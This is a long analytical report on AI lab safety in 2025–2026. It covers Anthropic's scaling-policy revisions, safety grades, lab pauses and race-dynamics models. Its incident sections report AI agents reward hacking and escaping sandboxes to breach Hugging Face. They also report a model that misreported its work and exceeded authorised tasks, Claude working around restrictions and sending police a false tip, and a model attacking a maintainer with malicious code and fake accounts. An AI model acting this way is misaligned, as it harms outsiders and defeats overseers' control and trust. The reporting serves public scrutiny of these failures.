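- Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. Samin dates the removal of this promise to October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records it only under March 2025, and the summary of that update on the company's website leaves it out.
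- In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level, so that it no longer had to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level.

The first two changes are the clearest cases of quiet weakening at any lab. Anthropic made the third publicly, arguing that biological weapons misuse would probably come from many people tricking the model, not from an employee stealing it. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the week before it had to meet it, which invites suspicion.

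Samin's other charges are harder to check against a document. He reported that Dario Amodei had told people in private that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, which it now does. If Amodei said this, some early supporters have a real grievance, but there is no agreed wording to check. Samin also objected that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI laws while presenting itself as pro-regulation. This is more a charge of inconsistency than of a broken promise, and Anthropic later supported California's SB-53.

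### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them |
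| Rivals | A footnote allows weaker safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | The main text separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to all labs |
| Theft of models by governments | Anthropic must protect against it at a later level | Anthropic recommends this protection to all labs |
| AI that automates AI research | At the first threshold, a model that can replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic must show that it has controlled the risks | At a single, higher threshold, a model that can fit two years of progress into one, Anthropic recommends that labs make such a case |
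| Chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must keep its current safeguards on capable models | The same |
| Reporting | Reports on each model's abilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models and says whether the benefits justify the risk |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, since the research institute RAND describes its own top security level as "currently not possible". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

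Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had always said it might do so if rivals did not follow. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy to him as depending on other companies. The policy's text partly supports both of them. The escape clause was in a footnote, while the policy was written as a public commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

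In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke the commitments. He himself objects that people relied on them when making important decisions. A footnote allowed Anthropic to drop the pause commitment, but that is little comfort to someone who took a job there because of that commitment. The fairest verdict is that Anthropic weakened its central promise openly, after presenting it as stronger than it was.

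The new version also changed the safeguards the company starts with. If two labs both follow the old policy, each begins with strong safeguards and relaxes them only if the other is lax, so both can stay strict indefinitely. If both follow the new policy, each begins with weaker safeguards and waits for strong evidence that the other has better ones before strengthening its own. Both could then keep the weaker safeguards indefinitely, even though each would be willing to adopt stronger ones if the other did.

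Later versions made some parts of the policy stricter and others looser. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. In May it redefined the threshold for novel biological weapons. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold if it gave "significant" help to a capable team. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires that the model be able to stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could do the work. That is harder to meet, but the weapon now needs to be only as bad as COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far worse.

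### A threshold comes due

Under Anthropic's new policy, the threshold for automated research is AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In the company's example, compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, a ninefold gain overall, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it already had. In the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, the company said that this model had probably not met the threshold.

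Anthropic's old policy used nearly the same definition for a danger level that would have required the company to put much stronger safeguards in place or stop. The new policy requires it to pursue a list of safety goals, publish its reasoning and accept outside review. The promise Anthropic gave up in February would therefore have begun to matter within nine months. Anthropic could reply that the old thresholds applied to actual models, none of which had crossed this one.

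The outside review has shown some independence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to the company's unpublished data. Five days before the announcement, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

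Williams and Freund had predicted another benefit. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a strong incentive not to admit that it had reached a dangerous level, because the admission would have had such serious consequences for the company. They preferred a weak but honest promise to a strong one that the company would always find reasons not to trigger. The November announcement fits their view quite well. It also shows the drawback of a weaker promise, which is that the admission leads to little change.

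Anthropic has met some of its new goals too. It built an automated system to look for ways around its biological weapons filters and compared it with the hundreds of outsiders it pays for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but the goal was a hard research task with a deadline.

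### Revision and retreat

A responsible lab can be expected to change its safety policy over time. In 2023 chatbots could barely use a computer, and nobody knew which tests would still be informative three years later. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its staff to rush, and that more time produced better tests. Keeping the original interval would have made its models less safe.

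Such a change follows from learning something about the danger or how to measure it. Anthropic made the February rewrite because it concluded that acting alone required too great a sacrifice and might do no good, not because it had found powerful AI to be less dangerous than it had thought. It still recommends that the industry take the measures it thinks would keep the risk low, but it no longer promises to take them alone, so the rewrite is a retreat. The retreat may have been wise if pausing would only have handed the lead to less careful companies, but that justification depends on a claim about rivals.

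On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later its new policy removed that threshold, just as it was beginning to apply, so it never really constrained the company. Anthropic had, however, already volunteered to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its new models, which was much of what the threshold would have required.

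Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a newer worry from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, about the separate "frontier compliance framework" Anthropic now has to satisfy laws such as SB-53. Calvin describes this framework as weaker and says it contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly things the company had done for safety, including its strict biological filters and its support for SB-53. Neither example addresses Calvin's point about the separate framework. If the law enforces only that framework, the public can't rely on ideals the company sets out in another document.

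### What outside graders found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, seven experts used public documents and a survey to judge nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They gave letter grades, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0.

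Anthropic scored highest in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C), according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, no company received an A in any area, and the experts called the whole industry's efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate".

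A year earlier, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gave the three leaders slightly lower scores of 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment between the two editions, but its total still rose by 0.02. The total is an average over six areas, so it can rise even when a lab drops the promise a reader may care about most. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the 2026 experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause at specified danger levels, and accused them of "moving the goalposts".

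Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, against fixed criteria, so their results are easier to check but go out of date quickly. Anthropic's top score of 34% was for a policy the company replaced two months after the study appeared.

Grades of this kind can show that a company has no plan for some danger, or has not said who makes the final decision. They are much worse at showing what happens in a busy week before a launch. A company can raise its score by hiring someone who writes good policies. It can also lose points for not answering questions, since outsiders can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral, which publishes its models for anyone to download and modify, complained that the index does not suit its way of working. The complaint has some merit, because a company that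 cannot see its customers can hardly apply a rule about monitoring them, but not being able to see them is itself a risk.

No one who grades labs' safety frameworks observed OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, and the framework then in force would have received the same grades whether those tests took a week or six months.

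## Where labs held back in 2026, and where their safeguards failed

A lab that cared nothing for safety could easily publish a good safety policy it didn't mean to follow, but it would be unlikely to give up sales or a lead over rivals for safety's sake. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models or training on safety grounds. In the same year their models broke out of test environments, hacked another company and sent the police a false tip about a murder.

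### What the labs gave up

Anthropic held back Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from February to June, longer than either lab held back anything else that year. The one exception was a limited release in April that gave some organisations time to repair their systems. Amodei later wrote on X that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay about Anthropic. He was judging his own decision, and a limited release still brings in some revenue and plenty of publicity. Even so, four months is a long time in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

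OpenAI's pauses came after something had gone wrong. When it disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, it said it was tightening its controls even if this slowed research (*OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation*, The Indian Express, 2026). By mid-August it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

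OpenAI paused again in late September, but this time it halted only the training of its top models on tasks that involve external tools, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. An agent had got around limits on its internet access. The second pause suggests that the August changes had not been enough. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses, so neither kept it out of the market for long. The heavier monitoring it introduced in August was a more lasting burden.

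On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always disclose accurately what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The improvement and the faults may be connected, because a model that rarely gives up will sometimes carry on past a limit. OpenAI had warned in its technical report on the July breach that persistence "can amplify misalignment".

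Shelving the model probably cost OpenAI less than it might seem. The company kept selling GPT-6 Astra and had released version 6.2 by late November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. It also had a commercial reason to wait, because businesses will not keep paying for an agent that misreports its work. But a launch would have brought in revenue at once, before the complaints arrived, so a company that cared only about the next quarter might well have gone ahead.

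Anthropic's latest delay is the clearest case of a lab slowing down without an accident forcing it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, six weeks is half that lead. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

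Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had also already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market filing of 26 October, which listed it among the risks to investors. The essay still accepts that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the pause might be part of Anthropic's normal cycle, because the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to use its chips for later stages of their training. Another reader replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would blow the whistle. The risk of a whistleblower makes an outright sham unlikely,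 but it doesn't show how much pretraining Anthropic would have done in those six weeks without the pause. Outside evaluators now work inside the company and might be able to find out, although Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the labs have not given them the full access they promised.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence of whether investors thought the delay was costly. They had been able to read about the delay for a month, and index funds had to buy the shares that day.

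### How much time six weeks buys

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks it will hardly slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The group's median estimate, based on its modelling, is a slowdown of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

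The group uses a mathematical model of how AI progress speeds up as AI systems do more of the research. It estimates when certain capabilities would arrive with and without a given measure, and compares the dates. Anthropic's delay has a small effect because the company has postponed one training run without stopping its research. During the six weeks, its staff can use existing models to help find better methods, then apply those methods when the run starts. By the group's estimate, the 42-day delay sets progress back by two or three days.

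OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on pretraining. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), he conceded that the proposal has a weakness because labs also make models more capable after pretraining, for instance by having them practise tasks.

The same modelling makes Anthropic's 14-day wait look more useful than its six-week delay, provided the company keeps to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

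| Measure | Median delay in the group's modelling |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Each new model waits 14 days before it helps with AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Each new model waits 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |

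A short wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, while the six-week delay happens once. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would postpone it by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two".

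The reliability of these figures depends on the model used to produce them. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low and says the uncertainty about the longer waiting periods is high. His group also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, so it was unlikely to rate six weeks highly. But it did call Anthropic's 14-day wait "non-negligible".

The estimate concerns only when dangerous AI arrives, and postponing that date is not the only reason to delay. If Anthropic uses the time to make its next model harder to steal, the world is safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. The delay may also set Anthropic back commercially by closer to six weeks than three days, because customers pay for finished models and this one will probably be late. Anthropic can absorb that more easily than it once could. METR estimated in the autumn that the company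 was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's worst failure of the year began as a safety test of how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model used only internally, could exploit software flaws. Staff had switched off some safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide the models' hacking ability. Many copies of the models worked as agents, each in its own sandbox. Some stopped trying to solve the test problems and looked for the answers instead, which were on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

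OpenAI's technical report, Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*, and Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, give these dates:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board that the agents have set up on an internal system.
- **Early July:** Agents break into that system and cause an outage.
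- **11 to 13 July:** Agents that have reached the internet enter Hugging Face's systems and copy four private code repositories.
- **19 July:** OpenAI detects suspicious activity.
- **20 July:** OpenAI tells Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. OpenAI said the agents had not affected any customer data or products.

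Part of the cause was missing knowledge. The agents cheated, and nobody knows how to train a capable model that reliably won't. Researchers call this reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, and OpenAI described it as a common problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also mentions "difficult tasks without a safe exit". An agent that cannot solve a problem and has no approved way to stop may look for an unapproved way to finish. The agents also escaped through a flaw that OpenAI did not know about and so could not have fixed.

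But OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the safeguards it uses on its public products would have detected the incident. It had not applied them to these tests. Lack of knowledge can't explain that, and lack of money is not a good explanation either, because OpenAI found the resources for much heavier monitoring within weeks of the breach. It had used its safeguards mainly where customers could be harmed, although its most capable model was running elsewhere.

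The labs had good reason to expect that agents would break out of tests. In May, METR had published an account of 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all supplied models and private information for the account. An OpenAI team had also seen a specific sign of trouble about six weeks before the attack.

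The sign is obvious in hindsight, but it may not have stood out at the time, because the company runs thousands of agents and many of them do odd things. OpenAI's response to the outage in early July is harder to excuse. By then agents had damaged the company's own systems, and it still did not stop them before they reached someone else's systems.

It is difficult to say whether haste was to blame, partly because OpenAI restricted the outside inquiry. It let in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, for a few days. It also limited them to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own report covers the full two months in less depth. An inquiry into haste would need to establish who saw the warnings in May and early July, what else those people had to do, and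 whether they had the authority to stop the tests. The independent researchers had no mandate to examine those weeks. Outside testers later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since expanded that monitoring.

OpenAI deserves some credit for going public only two days after it noticed the activity, but it did not have much choice. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and already suspected a frontier lab because the attacker was so sophisticated.

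### Anthropic's models on real websites

Anthropic's failures did less damage but were in some ways more basic. On 9 October the company reported that, during tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

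In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. Fortune reported that the police were angrier that it took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay they called "unacceptable".

Here too, Anthropic only partly understands why a model works around a restriction, and it has no complete way to prevent it. But a model can't send anything to the police from a test that has no connection to the internet. After the October review, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It could have done so in July, although a test on an imitation website is less realistic and may miss behaviour that appears on a real one. The company appears either to have accepted a risk to strangers for the sake of a better test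 or not to have thought about the risk at all. Its reaction suggests that the second explanation is closer to the truth, which would make this an ordinary oversight.

The two-month lag looks more like a problem of resources or attention. A lab's agents produce far more text than its staff can read, so the lab has to rely on AI to search it, which does not always work well. When METR used AI models to help analyse the Hugging Face incident, its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found them "very credulous", because the rogue agents' reasoning often persuaded them. But Anthropic had strong reason to look hard, because every lab knew from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July what agents might do during tests, and Anthropic had found escapes of its own that summer.

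### A government tester makes the same mistake

A third incident happened outside the labs. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found that no harm had resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

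*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes how the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often answered that such an attack would be harmful when the researchers asked it separately. Teaching a model what counts as harm is not enough to make it act accordingly, and nobody yet knows what would be. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

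The institute sells nothing, so commercial pressure can't explain why its test could reach real people. Its skilled testers, whose only job is safety, made much the same mistake as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the same month. This is evidence against blaming every lapse at a lab on greed or competition. Competition may still have contributed earlier, if it led Anthropic to build a model this capable before the company could control the model's behaviour.

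### What senior people decide and what they overlook

Since July OpenAI has also disclosed that one of its models accessed an Australian health database, and has said it may find more cases. US congressman Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express he could not be sure the Hugging Face breach was unprecedented, because companies still report such incidents voluntarily. A lab that searches its logs carefully and publishes what it finds will appear less safe than one that doesn't search them. The public record therefore can't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic had more failures than xAI or Meta, or were only more open about them.

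Anthropic and OpenAI both sometimes accept setbacks for the sake of safety. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, concedes that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, though at other times it does not, and sometimes events force it to act. Events also forced OpenAI's August pause. Both companies were under pressure from within their industry too. The AI Daily Brief lists coverage of a statement in which more than 1,100 AI workers asked the US government to help slow development. A pause is just as useful when a company makes it under pressure, though it may be less admirable.

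The companies made these sacrifices when a senior person had to decide whether to train or release a model. The failures started with smaller questions, such as whether a test needed internet access or who should follow up on an odd message board in May. A head of safety who can cancel a launch over bad test results still cannot personally check every test environment, and depends on routines that ensure someone else does. OpenAI and Anthropic had skilled safety teams throughout the summer, but their routines for running tests did not catch these mistakes.

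## How competition and money press on safety

Competition can make every lab less careful, even if no one at any lab wants that. Researchers worked out the basic mechanism years before any company had a dangerous model to sell.

### A race between teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which would leave every team with a payoff of zero.

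The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing, which is called enmity in the model. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who builds the AI as long as it works, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how able anyone is. A team that cuts its safety a little gains a slightly better chance of winning and accepts a slightly higher chance of disaster if it wins. It keeps cutting until the gain and the cost balance, which happens when

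safety = µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

where µ is the range of the teams' abilities. A larger µ means that ability matters more and risk-taking less. If µ and enmity are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. But if two teams halve their enmity, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

The risk for two teams rises from 50% to 67% when they know each other's abilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut back on safety. Frontier labs are close to this situation, since each can test the others' products.

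In this model, a team that believes its rivals would misuse powerful AI has high enmity and so takes more risks, even if it isn't motivated by greed or dislike.

The model assumes a single race with a single winner, but real labs have released dozens of AI models. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that a race without a finish line creates similar pressure if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledged that being first sometimes brings no such advantage, because latecomers can copy the leader's work and avoid its mistakes.

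### Why two careful labs might both race

A made-up game shows why good intentions may not be enough. Two labs each choose to go carefully or fast. If they choose the same speed, they split a prize of 100 equally. If only one goes fast, it can expect 90 and its rival 10, barring a catastrophe. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing, and its probability is 2% if both are careful, 6% if one goes fast and 10% if both do. Two careful labs can therefore each expect 98% of 50, or 49.

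| | Lab B is careful | Lab B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 49 each | A gets 9.4, B gets 84.6 |
| **Lab A goes fast** | A gets 84.6, B gets 9.4 | 45 each |

Lab A gains 35.6 by going fast, whatever Lab B does, and the same is true of Lab B. So both go fast. Each ends up with 45 instead of 49, and the risk of catastrophe is five times as high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The staff of both labs might much prefer the careful outcome, but neither lab can bring it about alone.

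Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI, thought AI companies could face a problem of this kind. OpenAI acknowledged in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) that competition could cause AI developers "to under-invest in safety". The researchers thought companies would cooperate more easily if they trusted each other, gained a lot from shared caution, lost a lot from shared recklessness, and had little to lose from a rival's cheating and little to gain from their own. The two labs in the game fall far short of the last two conditions. For example, a careful lab drops from 49 to 9.4 if its rival cheats.

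Making the catastrophe more likely does little to stop the race. If the other lab is going fast, a lab does better by being careful only if the risk when both go fast exceeds 81%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more extreme result, in which players race however large the catastrophe is. The catastrophe would hurt the loser of the race as much as the winner, so its size doesn't affect whether racing is the better choice for either player.

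Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. The experts rated competition between developers among the five most severe. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, though $100 billion of damage was enough to count as a catastrophe.

It is much harder to say how much competition speeds up AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three follow the limit on research that is best for them jointly, it takes 69 months and the risk is about 4%.

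Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the labs' sensitivity to competition so that they would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't confirm that competition makes labs race. It is more useful for comparing remedies. In it, slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because the lab's rivals slow down less than it does. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed, so in the model each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up.

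### An experiment on racing

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race of this kind. Their main analysis covered 338 participants. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

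The researchers found no difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90% and when it was 60%, although they had predicted safer play at 90%. A separate measure of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

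These patterns need to be tested again, because the researchers found them only after their planned predictions had failed. The experiment also can't show how people would have behaved without a rival, since everyone had one. Real labs, though, have less reason to be careful than the players did in one respect, because a setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI catastrophe would mostly hit other people.

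At least one real case looks similar. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model in January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some of its own releases, according to Nolan's *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (2025).

### What a company can lose

Limited liability gives a company less reason to be careful, even if it has no rivals. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so if the company does more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest. This is why a six-week delay could benefit society overall but still leave the owners of a $2 trillion lab worse off.

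Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon easily could. Smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to ask their investors for more money. Anthropic now takes in nearly that much in a quarter, so it could pay such a bill more easily today. But no lab could pay for damage in the tens of trillions of dollars.

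Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, used to treat limited liability as the industry's main problem, but came to think that the race for market share distorts decisions more. Trout doubts that Altman or Elon Musk would run their companies very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

A more immediate worry for a young company is running out of money, because it spends its investors' cash long before it makes a profit. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, by one estimate that Trout cites, and its own projections implied a loss of $14 billion in 2026. If such a company stops growing, its investors may give up on it, and it may have to close or sell itself to someone who will push harder. Its managers will think more about falling behind than about a rare disaster. If they expect to go bankrupt unless they release a product soon, the threat of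 being bankrupted by an accident won't deter them much.

Each lab also has some reason to wait for another to pay for safety research, because a lab that publishes a discovery helps its rivals too.

The game with two labs also depends on the limit on losses, since each lab loses only its share of the prize in a catastrophe. Going fast gains a lab 35.6 and adds four percentage points to the risk. If the lab also counted the harm to everyone else, and put that harm at more than 890 (35.6 ÷ 0.04), or about nine times the whole prize, it would go carefully whatever its rival did. Most people would put human extinction far higher than that. A lab leader who cares about human life and still races must therefore reject some of the game's assumptions, most likely the one that racing adds to the danger.

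### "If we stop, someone less careful wins"

The usual reason for rejecting that assumption is that a careful lab makes the race safer by taking part. The full argument has five premises:

1. If we stop, our rivals will carry on.
2. One of them will build very powerful AI about as soon as we would have.
3. That rival will be less careful than we would have been.
4. If we stay at the front, we can use our position to make the outcome safer.
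5. Our taking part does not add more danger to the race than it removes.

The first two premises are fairly strong if "stop" means closing down, since several rich companies would remain. They are weaker if "stop" means slowing down, because rivals may slow down too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a lab that acts on the first premise helps to make it true.

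The third premise, that a less careful lab would take their place if they stopped, is popular at several labs. OpenAI's founders set it up partly because they did not trust Google with the technology. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to take more care, and Musk presented xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI and Google. Staff at each company can sincerely believe that theirs is the responsible one, but they can't all be right. If two labs lead the field, and either would win if the other stopped, at most one of them can be right that its replacement would be less careful.

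One of them may still be right, and Anthropic has some evidence for the fourth premise. It held Mythos back for months while other organisations repaired their systems, and a less careful company that had built the same model first might have released it at once. But a lead makes the world safer only if the lab eventually uses it to act more cautiously. Under this argument, the lab always has a reason to put that off a little longer, since a less careful rival is nearly always close behind.

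The fifth premise gets the least attention. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the careful lab wins and 15% if its rival does. If the careful lab stays out, the rival wins and the risk is 15%. If it races and wins half the time, the average risk falls to 10%. But if the closer race leads both labs to test less, and this adds six percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the average becomes 16%, which is higher than if the careful lab had stayed out. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team usually raises the danger. Some labs' safety frameworks also let them relax their own rules in response to rivals' behaviour.

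Even if all five premises hold, they justify taking only slightly more care than a competing lab, which may be far too little if that lab is reckless.

### The law against agreeing to slow down

The labs' obvious way out of the game is to agree to be careful together, but antitrust law exists largely to stop rivals from making agreements that reduce competition. Askell and colleagues pointed out that companies in a price war also face a dilemma, and that the public benefits when they fail to escape it.

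In September 2026 Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let rival labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed variations on the idea within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Within days four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

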